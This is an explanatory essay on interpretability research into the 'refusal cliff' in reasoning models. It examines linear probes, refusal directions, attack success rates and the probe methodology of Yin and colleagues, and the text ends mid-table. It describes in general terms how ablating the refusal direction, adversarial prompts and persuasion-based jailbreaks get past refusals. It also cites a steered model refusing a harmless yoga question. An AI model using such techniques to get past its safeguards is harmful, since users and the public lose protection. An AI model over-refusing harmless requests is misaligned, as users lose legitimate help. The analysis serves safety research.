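# The refusal cliff at the end of reasoning traces

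## Reasoning traces, refusals and how a model's hidden states are read

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* that when several open reasoning models are given a harmful request, their internal activity suggests they will refuse through nearly all of the reasoning, but this signal drops near the end and the models comply. The paper calls this drop the refusal cliff. Whether the name fits depends on how these models produce text and on what researchers can learn from their internal activity.

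### From prompt to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In an ordinary chat model, the user's prompt comes first, a few fixed template tokens mark its end, and the answer follows. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before the answer.

Suppose a user asks what 17 times 6 is. The trace might run "ten sixes make 60, seven sixes make 42, so 102". The model then writes the end-of-thinking template, which consists of a closing tag and line breaks, followed by the answer, "17 times 6 is 102". The template hardly varies between questions, while the trace varies enormously in length and content. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that the reasoning model of that name uses fewer than 100 tokens on a sum like 1+1 and an average of 8,793 on problems from 2024 mathematics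 competitions. After a trace of that length, the template is a handful of tokens at the end of several thousand.

A chat model's first words, typically "Sorry" or "Sure", are already part of its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) conclude that whether such a model refuses has to be settled at the boundary between prompt and answer. A chat model can start to comply and break off a sentence later. But they also cite earlier work in which safety training mainly altered the probabilities of the first few output tokens, so the opening words do seem to largely determine whether the model refuses.

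Whether a reasoning model refuses could be settled at the start of its trace, at any later sentence, or in the transition from trace to answer. A refusal signal that vanishes in the last few tokens of the trace would suggest the transition, while resampling experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues point, for some prompts, to the opening sentence. In those experiments, the "decision" is the point in the text after which repeated runs mostly end the same way, and it need not involve deliberation in any human sense.

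Template tokens carry no content of their own, but they can affect whether a chat model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes an experiment that deleted the template tokens after the user's instruction. The refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama3-Instruct-8B, from 100% to 85.3% for Llama2-Chat-7B, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. The template at the end of a reasoning trace has a different position and function, so the comparison is only an analogy.

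### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

Inside the model every token has a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a fixed code for that token, and passes through a stack of layers. No layer replaces it. Each one reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. If xᵢ is the vector at token position i as it enters a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

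x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (entering the next layer) = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from those probabilities. A hidden state is the vector at one position and one layer. Researchers who measure hidden states must therefore choose a position and a layer, and their choices vary.

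Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads running in parallel. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), each head gathers information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, giving some positions more weight than others, and writes it into the current residual stream. To do this, the head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, averages the results with weights that sum to one, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the current stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine which positions a head copies information from and what information it copies.

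Since the outputs of the heads in a layer add up, a researcher can calculate what one head contributed at one position, or scale that contribution down to zero and run the model again. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads erase information by reading it from the residual stream and writing back its negative. It is harder to trace how later layers use the altered sum, because the MLPs are not linear and the effects of several changes no longer just add up.

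The closing tag in the end-of-thinking template has the same embedding after a soup recipe as after a request for a weapon. If the hidden state at the tag differs between the two, attention introduced the difference, at that layer or a lower one. Yin and colleagues rely on this argument when they look for attention heads responsible for the cliff.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input. For refusal it has this form:

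P(refusal) = sigmoid(W·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. W·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts W·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12.

To fit W and b, a researcher collects hidden states from texts whose outcome is known, labels each one 1 for a refusal and 0 for an ordinary answer, and runs a logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups. This doesn't change the language model. The fitted probe works on any hidden state of the right length, so a researcher can apply it at every token of a trace and plot the probabilities as a curve, which is how Yin and colleagues found their drop.

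The probe's probability depends only on a hidden state's position along the direction of W, so movement at right angles to W has no effect on it, however large. The sigmoid also compresses changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall in the sum from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, which is barely visible on a plot, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27.

Hidden states are read with a weighted sum because it can succeed only if the information already lies along a single direction. A large network trained on hidden states might learn to compute whether a request is harmful, so its success would reveal little about the model under study. An intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses that direction when it writes its answer, since a good fit doesn't show this.

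### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the intervention in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens after the instruction. Then, for every layer and every one of those tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

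r = (mean of h over harmful instructions) − (mean of h over harmless instructions)

This left them with many candidate vectors for each model. They tested these on separate prompts to choose one as the model's refusal direction. They kept the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

Removing r means subtracting from each hidden state its component along r. The operation is h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, and Arditi and colleagues applied it at all layers and token positions. The unmodified models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With r removed, they refused fewer of them and gave unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information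 could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless instructions, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method to contrast prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. In the chat models studied in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, hidden states at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses, and the two groupings do not always match. A vector called a refusal direction may therefore partly track whether the instruction is harmful.

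There may also be more than one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of directions in chat models, and any direction in these cones could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a task is beyond the model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering a model along any of these directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so a single direction works better as a practical tool than as a description of the mechanism.

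Most of this evidence comes from chat models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed directions computed from refused and answered prompts in four reasoning models, harmful compliance rose in all four. But the effect was less reliable than in chat models, and the removal typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from everything else the model does in reasoning models. Yin and colleagues cite the single direction as the reason a linear probe should work on reasoning models. Their probe may well work, but its weights W are computed differently from r, so the two vectors are not guaranteed to point the same way.

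### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure the safety of the answers users receive by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues use a classifier model, LlamaGuard-4, to judge each answer, and they treat the refusal rate on harmful prompts as one minus the attack success rate. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since it counts evasive or muddled answers as refusals if they aren't harmful.

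The attack success rate depends heavily on the set-up. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer write to its refusal direction. With the default system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), the attack success rate was 22.6%. Without it, the rate was 79.9% for the same weights and 159 harmful requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead use a graded score from 0 to 1 that also accounts for how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. For these reasons, percentages from different papers are rarely comparable, and a change within one experiment is more informative than the absolute figure.

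### How reasoning models get their reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, was trained this way, producing 16 attempts at each question. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the score of each attempt as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct attempt scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the proper tags, neither of which has anything to do with harm. DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, including one with a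 safety reward model that scored the reasoning trace along with the answer. DeepSeek had built that reward model from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe.

Developers make a distilled model by fine-tuning a smaller model to reproduce reasoning traces and answers from a stronger one, called the teacher. Yin and colleagues divide the models they test into those trained with reinforcement learning and those that were distilled. The first group contains QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes4, and the second contains three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and two named RealSafe-R1. A model's family name doesn't reliably indicate how it was trained. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was distilled and had no reinforcement learning, while its much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was trained with it.

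Nearly all the experiments on the cliff include two distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made them from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and published the weights, so anyone can read their hidden states. It trained both without reinforcement learning, going through the same roughly 800,000 samples two or three times. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek had sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

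No documentation mentions safety training for the two small models either, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note. *DeepSeek-R1* counts the samples under mathematics, code, science, logic and "general". For the larger Llama-based model, with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek started from a version with "Instruct" in its name, Meta's label for models already tuned to converse and to refuse. The names of the two small starting models don't include that label. If the names are accurate, any disposition the two small models have to refuse came from the text of their original training or from imitating their teacher.

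## The experiment that found the cliff

Reasoning models often answer harmful requests that a safe model would refuse. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether these models fail to detect the harm or detect it and answer anyway. They couldn't tell from the trace alone, because earlier studies they cite found that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model arrives at its answer. They therefore trained a refusal probe to read the hidden states.

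### The models and the prompts

The paper lists ten models. The five trained with reinforcement learning are Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork AI's Skywork-OR1, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and Nous Research's Hermes4. The five distilled models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, RealSafe-R1-7B and RealSafe-R1-8B.

The two RealSafe models are useful for comparison because they were made from models that refuse much less. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made them by training DeepSeek's distilled models on a further 15,000 reasoning traces, which DeepSeek-R1 had written under explicit instructions about refusing. According to the model card *RealSafe R1 7B*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refuses 55.06% of malicious queries from the StrongReject benchmark, and RealSafe-R1-7B refuses 99.78%. When a jailbreaking method called PAP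 adds persuasive arguments to the queries, the rates are 37.16% and 97.99%. These two 7B models have the same architecture and share most of their training, so a difference between their hidden states is easier to attribute to safety training than a difference between a Qwen model and a Phi model would be.

Yin and colleagues took harmful prompts from three public collections. AdvBench and JailbreakBench contain direct requests for harmful material. WildJailbreak has a subset of direct requests and an adversarial subset, whose prompts use deception or manipulation to get past a model's safeguards.

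Safety varied widely between the models. Some did reasonably well on AdvBench and WildJailbreak, but many were very easy to attack, especially with adversarial prompts. Before any repair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an attack success rate of 31.2% on JailbreakBench and 38.0% on WildJailbreak. The rates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were 32.0% and 19.0%. Both models still avoided a harmful answer to about two thirds of the JailbreakBench prompts, so "poorly aligned" here describes models that fail on a sizeable minority of requests.

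### Training the probe

To collect refusals for the probe, Yin and colleagues gave a model prompts from AdvBench and kept the responses that had a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" in their first 32 tokens. For the ordinary answers, they took harmless prompts and compliant replies from UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations.

They then fed each example back into the model as a single text containing the user's prompt, the chain of thought and the end-of-thinking template, but not the answer. From each run they saved one vector, the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the template. The model computes the first token of its answer from this vector, so the probe learned to predict what a model was about to do from its state just before it began to answer.

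They balanced the classes by randomly discarding examples from the larger one. They trained the probe on 80% of the data, held back 20% for validation, and kept the version from training with the highest validation accuracy. The paper reports 256 examples. If that figure includes both the training and validation sets, the validation set has about 51 examples, and the reported accuracy of over 95% means the probe made at most two mistakes.

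The probe was trained for only five epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 256, so each update of its weights uses up to 256 examples. All the training examples fit into one batch, so these settings, taken at face value, produce one update per epoch and five in total. The training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at each update, so no weight can have moved much more than 0.005.

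Five small steps can be enough because each hidden state has so many entries, 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. If the two classes differ by 0.5 in each entry and every weight has moved by 0.005 in the direction that separates them, W·h differs between the classes by 4,096 × 0.5 × 0.005, or about 10, which is plenty to tell them apart. The probe's success after so little training suggests that the classes lie far apart in the model's hidden states, perhaps because all the refusals come from harmful prompts and all the ordinary answers from harmless ones. Neither class contains harmful requests that the model went on to answer, although the probe was meant to explain those cases.

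Since the validation examples came from the same sources as the training examples, Yin and colleagues also tested the probe on JailbreakBench. They report high accuracy there too, and conclude that a linear probe on the hidden states reliably predicts refusal. The test shows that the probe had not just memorised the wording of AdvBench, but like the training, it only covers predictions made at the end of the trace.

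### From one position to the whole trace

After fitting the probe, Yin and colleagues applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The refusal score at each token is the probability that the probe assigns to a refusal. At the last token of the template, the score means what it did in training. In the middle of the trace, it measures how similar the hidden state is, along the direction of W, to the model's states just before it refuses. Yin and colleagues interpret the score as the model's "refusal intention" at that moment, which assumes that the direction means the same thing at every position.

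Traces differ in length, so the researchers rescaled the token positions. On their horizontal axis, 0 is the first token of the prompt and 100 is the last token of the reasoning. This let them overlay a 400-token trace on a 4,000-token one and look for a common shape.

The models that do poorly on the safety benchmarks share a pattern. Their refusal score climbs gradually, then stays high for a long stretch that Yin and colleagues call the plateau. At the final token positions the score falls abruptly, which is the refusal cliff. The researchers interpret the fall as a switch in the model's internal intention, from rejecting the request to complying with it.

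Yin and colleagues report little or no cliff in Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which did well on the benchmarks, and add that the score in such models may even rise as the reasoning ends. For their closer measurements of the cliff, they use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These two pairs of models differ in training as well as safety. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking were trained with reinforcement learning, while the two DeepSeek models are distilled, so comparing the pairs does not separate the effect of good alignment from that of the training method. The RealSafe models, which are distilled and refuse almost everything, are better suited to separating the two.

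### Where the cliff lies and how large it is

According to Yin and colleagues, the score falls only in the last few tokens of the reasoning, immediately before the answer. These tokens make up the end-of-thinking template, so they add no new argument. The score is still high when the model has written all of its argument and begins the template.

Yin and colleagues also plot refusal scores at each layer of the two small DeepSeek models and find that the cliff grows considerably towards the final layers. Some of this growth is inevitable, because the closing tag starts with the same embedding for every request, and its score can depend on the request only as attention brings in information, layer by layer.

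Beyond that, the layer-by-layer result is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues describe training a probe on the last layer but don't say whether the scores for shallower layers come from that probe or from new ones. If they reused the last-layer probe, a small cliff in an early layer could mean that early layers represent refusal along a different direction. Hidden states also tend to grow longer with depth, as more layers add their outputs, and a longer vector gives a larger W·h for the same angle. If each layer had its own probe, the growth of the cliff would be better evidence of where in the network the change takes place.

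The plateau is as important to their argument as the cliff, because a drop from a middling score would suggest that the model had been unsure throughout. Yin and colleagues therefore compare the plateau with the average refusal score on ordinary prompts and with the plateau of well-aligned models from the same family. They find that the poorly aligned models plateau at a level comparable to the well-aligned ones, and they take this as evidence that the poorly aligned models recognise the harm in the request.

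How informative this comparison is depends on which related models were used. The paper describes them as well-aligned variants, family models and strongly aligned instruction-tuned models. For the DeepSeek models, the RealSafe versions would be the natural choice. An ordinary instruction-tuned model writes no reasoning trace, so its plateau would have to be measured on other text. Each model also has its own probe, trained on that model's hidden states, so a score of 0.9 from one probe need not mean the same signal strength as 0.9 from another. The comparison with ordinary prompts avoids this problem because the same model and probe can supply both values.

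Yin and colleagues also report that the cliff shrinks when they cut the reasoning short and force the model to answer. They take this as a sign that the reasoning itself contributes to the cliff.

### How the vertical axis shapes the curve

The sigmoid's input is the logit, W·h + b. The sigmoid compresses changes near 0 and 1, so it can make a gradual change in the logit look sudden.

To see what this does to a whole curve, take a made-up trace in which the logit sinks at a constant rate from position 60 onwards:

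| Position on the 0–100 axis | Logit | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 100 | −2 | 0.119 |

As the logit falls from 6 to 2, the score drops by only 0.12, but as the logit falls from 2 to −2, the score drops by 0.76. A steady decline in the logit would therefore look like a plateau followed by a steep drop on a plot of the score. A plateau doesn't show that the underlying signal is constant, because the signal may have been weakening for some time before the score drops noticeably.

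But the sigmoid alone can't produce the cliff that Yin and colleagues describe. In the table, the visible drop still takes up a fifth of the axis. If the score stays near its plateau until the template and collapses within it, the logit must fall a long way in a few tokens, however it changed earlier.

Compression also affects the comparison between models. If the template lowers the logit by 4 in every case, the score for a harmful prompt with a starting logit of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.12. For a harmless prompt that starts at −3, the score falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and for a well-aligned model that starts at 9, it falls from 0.9999 to 0.993. Only the first drop would look like a cliff on a plot, even though the logit fell by the same amount in all three cases.

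This matters for an observation Yin and colleagues use later, that the cliff appears on harmful prompts but not on benign ones, even though the template is identical. The template may not have this effect on benign prompts, or their scores may already be too low to show a fall. A plot of the logits would distinguish the two. Models whose scores rise at the end are more informative, because a hidden fall can't appear as a rise. In those models, at least, the end of the reasoning doesn't seem to suppress refusal.

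### How the horizontal axis shapes the curve

Rescaling the positions leaves the template very little room on the plot. If the prompt and the trace together come to 1,000 tokens, each unit of the axis covers 10 tokens. A four-token template then takes up 0.4 of a unit, after position 99, which is 0.6 millimetres on a plot 15 centimetres wide. At 8,000 tokens, each unit covers 80 tokens and the template takes up 0.05 of a unit.

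Any change within the template must therefore look like a vertical line, as would a change spread over the last sentence of the reasoning. In the 1,000-token example, a fall that began 10 tokens before the end would occupy 1.5 millimetres and be hard to distinguish from a fall within the template. Showing that the cliff occurs within the template therefore requires the scores of the individual tokens. Yin and colleagues mark the template region in their plots and describe the fall as highly localised to it.

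The first few units of the axis cover the prompt. A 50-token request followed by 950 tokens of reasoning fills the first 5 units, and a long adversarial prompt followed by a short trace fills many more. Part of the gradual rise may therefore happen while the model is still reading the request. A model that has read only "Explain how to" has nothing to refuse yet, and its score could rise as it reads the harmful part.

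Averaging many traces on one axis also makes some features easier to see than others. A fall in the template stays sharp however many traces are averaged, because it always lands at the right-hand edge. But if 100 traces each fell suddenly at a different place in the middle, their average would slope gently, with no cliff. A smooth plateau in the average is therefore compatible with individual traces whose scores jump up and down.

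Averaging over outcomes has a similar effect on the depth of the cliff. If a probe is over 95% accurate at the last token, a prompt that the model refuses should usually end with a high score. If a model refuses 68% of prompts with a final score of 0.95 and answers the other 32% with a final score of 0.05, the average ends at about 0.66, although about a third of the traces have lost nearly all their signal and the rest have lost almost none. The drop in an average curve therefore depends on how many prompts the model answers, as well as on what happens within each trace.

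### Recognition and suppression

Yin and colleagues write that the cliff suggests the poorly aligned models "are not inherently unsafe; rather, their refusal intentions are systematically suppressed". On this reading, the models correctly identify a harmful prompt and keep a strong intention to refuse while they reason, but something overrides that intention just before the answer.

The claim that the model recognizes harmful requests rests on the plateau. If the model's hidden states looked the same for a recipe request and a weapon request, the probe couldn't tell them apart, so sustained high scores on harmful prompts are good evidence that the hidden states carry information about harmfulness. It is less certain that this information shows the model preparing to refuse, because harm and refusal always occurred together in the training data.

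A falling score alone does not establish suppression, which implies that some part of the model pushes the refusal signal down and that the model would otherwise have refused. The score would fall in much the same way if the parts that had been writing the signal stopped writing it at the template. Distinguishing the two explanations requires finding the component responsible and intervening on it, and Yin and colleagues next looked for it among the attention heads.

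## What the refusal score can and cannot show

Yin and colleagues infer from a high plateau and a low final score that something suppressed an existing intention to refuse. They must assume that the probe's output measures such an intention, and does so at every token, including thousands of positions on which they never trained it. Both assumptions could be false even though the probe is highly accurate on the data they tested.

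### Harm or refusal

A simplified example shows why it matters that harm and refusal always coincide in the probe's training data. Let R be 1 when the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise, let H be 1 when the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the hidden state contains both. A probe could then compute

logit = a·R + c·H − 3

Any a and c that add up to 6 fit the training data equally well. All such probes give refusals of harmful prompts a logit of 3 and a score of 0.95, and answers to harmless prompts a logit of −3 and a score of 0.05. Their scores differ only when R and H differ, such as when the model is about to answer a harmful prompt (R = 0, H = 1). The score is then 0.12 with a = 5 and c = 1, but 0.88 with a = 1 and c = 5. The training data include no such case, so they give no reason to prefer one probe over the other.

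This would hardly matter if models represented harm and refusal as one thing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives good evidence that three chat models do not. It uses harmful instructions that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered to compute two average hidden states, and then measures which average a new hidden state is closer to:

s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

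Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so a positive s means h is nearer to the refused harmful instructions. The model's mistakes are the informative cases. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted mostly had a positive s, and harmless ones that it refused mostly had a negative s. At the last token of the template, the signs were reversed. The hidden states of accepted harmful requests therefore moved from the harmful side to the accepted side within a few tokens.

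Two experiments support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. In the first, the experimenters followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states of harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In the second, they fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those instructions hardly changed.

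The chat models write no reasoning trace, yet they show a harm signal followed by a compliance signal, so a similar sequence in a reasoning model could arise without any plan to refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because the chat-model experiment computes new averages at each position, while Yin and colleagues apply the same probe at every position.

The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely coupled at mid-depth and diverge most in the late layers. The last layer, which Yin and colleagues use, may therefore be a good place to distinguish them, but only if the probe's training examples include cases where one is present without the other.

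If the plateau reflected harm rather than refusal, it would still show that the model had detected the harm. But even that may not hold, because a probe can respond to wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a prompt to distinguish harmful requests, taken from AdvBench and similar collections, from ordinary instructions. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

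Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca instructions classified only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. After further paraphrasing changed the sentence patterns, it classified 96.0% as harmless. On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, false positive rates were 40 to 80%.

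The hidden states seem to contain better information than those classifiers extracted. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses the harmfulness signal, averaged over all layers at the end of the instruction, to classify harmless questions that the models had wrongly refused. The signal classified 100% of them correctly for Llama2, 78.5% for Llama3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. The probe that Yin and colleagues trained is more like the weaker classifiers, since it uses the last layer, the last token and AdvBench. It is also applied after a whole reasoning trace, which gives it more superficial cues, because a trace that leads to a refusal probably mentions laws, dangers and declining. Training a word-counting classifier on the text of the traces would show how well such cues alone can predict refusal.

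### One training position, thousands of others

A probe can't learn the right weight for a feature that doesn't vary in its training data. Suppose a hidden-state feature always equals 1 at the last template token but ranges from 0 to 5 inside the trace. A weight of 0.8 on that feature adds 0.8 to every training logit, but the constant b can offset this, so accuracy doesn't change. Inside the trace, the same feature can move the logit by up to 4, enough to raise a score from 0.12 to 0.88. Validation wouldn't reveal the problem, because every validation example also comes from the template.

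Hidden states at tokens just before an answer seem to vary in unusually few directions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated the number of independent directions with a statistic called the participation ratio. In four models, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the control token where the chat template ends and the model starts generating. At positions with ordinary content, it was above 33 in each of the three models with a reported figure. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, but its control token comes before the trace, so the end-of-thinking template may behave differently. If hidden states at that template also vary in few directions, a probe trained there has learned very little about most of the directions that vary in mid-trace.

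The model also predicts the first word of the answer from the last template token. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that "I" opens the large majority of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and almost none of its compliant answers, which often start with "The" or "To". A probe at this position could therefore be very accurate just by tracking how likely the next word is to be "I". This can't fully explain the plateau, because most words in a reasoning trace are not followed by "I", and a probe that tracked only this would have a low average score there. Still, a probe can predict refusal at one token by using a signal that doesn't indicate refusal a sentence earlier.

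A change of setting harms some probes much more than others. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.5% accurate on data like its training data but only 41.7% accurate on AdvBench. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on a model's activations do poorly on long contexts and conversations of several turns, so they may also do poorly on traces of thousands of tokens. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a more robust probe for a different kind of error, in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. Without being refitted, the probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, whether the experimenters changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference.

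*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) describes an intermediate case, using probes trained on hidden states from the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' average AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Guessing would give 0.5. The probes' outputs therefore still carry information after the shift, but they can't be assumed to be calibrated probabilities. A refusal score that plateaus at 0.9 may show that harmful traces differ from harmless ones along W without showing that the model is 90% likely to refuse.

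Those experiments changed the subject matter, but none of them moved a refusal probe from the template into the trace. Yin and colleagues partly address the concern that the score is inflated there. If position alone inflated it, harmless prompts would show a comparable plateau, and they find none. The inflation would have to come from something that appears mid-trace and mainly on harmful prompts, such as harmfulness itself or a discussion of the law.

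Earlier positions matter for refusal too. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds that chat models build their refusal most actively just after the word or phrase that carries the harmful meaning, before the final input token. A probe restricted to the final token would miss that stage, so looking further back is reasonable, but training a separate probe at each position would be safer.

The standard check on probes would not show whether Yin and colleagues' probe detects refusal specifically. Hewitt and Liang proposed the check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises the method: a researcher assigns random labels to the inputs, trains a second probe on them and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. A large difference, called high selectivity, means that the real probe isn't merely flexible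 enough to learn any labels. Yin and colleagues' probe would very likely pass, since it works on prompts it has not seen, but so would a probe for harmfulness or for the word "illegal".

### Why the final score had to be low

At the last template token, the probe predicts whether a refusal follows, as Yin and colleagues trained it to do. With equal numbers of refusals and ordinary answers and an accuracy of 95%, it must score at least 90% of the ordinary answers below 0.5, even if every mistake falls on them. A working probe therefore gives a low score when the model is about to comply. The low score at the end of the curve adds little to the attack success rate, which had already shown that the model complied.

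This argument has a gap, because the 95% comes from ordinary answers to harmless prompts. A probe that detected only harm would still give a high score to a harmful prompt that the model was about to answer. But Yin and colleagues find that the score falls in the models that answer many such prompts. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the probe detects only harm at every token. At the final token, the score evidently depends at least partly on whether the model will refuse.

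Either an accurate probe has to give a low score at the end of the trace, or information about harm has disappeared from the hidden state. Neither possibility shows what the model was going to do a hundred tokens earlier. Evidence for an earlier intention has to come from the plateau, and nobody has tested the probe's scores there against an outcome measured at those tokens.

Where the refusal score falls is more informative than where it ends. An accurate probe has to give a low score at the end, but the score could decline gradually, and Yin and colleagues report that it stays high until the template. This could reflect a sudden change in the model, but the template is also where the tokens become the kind the probe was trained on. If the score depended mostly on harm during the trace and mostly on the coming answer at the template, it would fall at exactly this point even if the model's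 plan hadn't changed.

A probe can also read a signal that the model doesn't use. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) gives an example from a different setting, in which a model infers a task from worked examples in its prompt. At the last token of the examples, a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy in each of the three layers tested. Setting the activations at that token to zero in a middle layer left the model's performance at 100%, so the model could do without the information at that position.

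Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid this problem by labelling hidden states according to what they cause. They ran a model on the same question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for just the answer. For each token of the reasoning, they replaced the hidden state just before the direct answer with the one at that token, then let the model continue. If the answer was right, they labelled the token's state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of the states were recovering on average. They then trained a probe to predict the label.

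A version of this test for refusal would take a state from the plateau, insert it at the end of the template and see whether the model refuses. If plateau states caused refusals far more often than states from harmless traces did, the word "intention" would have some basis. The test has a weakness, since a state about harm might cause a refusal in its new position even if it would not have caused one in its original position. It would still be much better than assuming that the probe's score means the same thing at every position.

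### The missing comparison groups

Ordinary harmless prompts show no cliff, but this is weak evidence about the template because their refusal scores start too low to fall far. Prompts that start with higher scores would be more informative.

Three accounts of the plateau are possible: the probe tracks preparation to refuse, real harm, or alarming wording. In each of them, suppose that the final score simply follows the outcome. The accounts then predict these scores in mid-trace and at the end:

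| Prompt and outcome | Preparation to refuse | Real harm | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompt, answered | low, low | low, low | low, low |
| Harmful prompt, answered | high, low | high, low | high, low |
| Harmful prompt, refused | high, high | high, high | high, high |
| Harmless prompt that looks harmful, answered | low, low | low, low | high, low |
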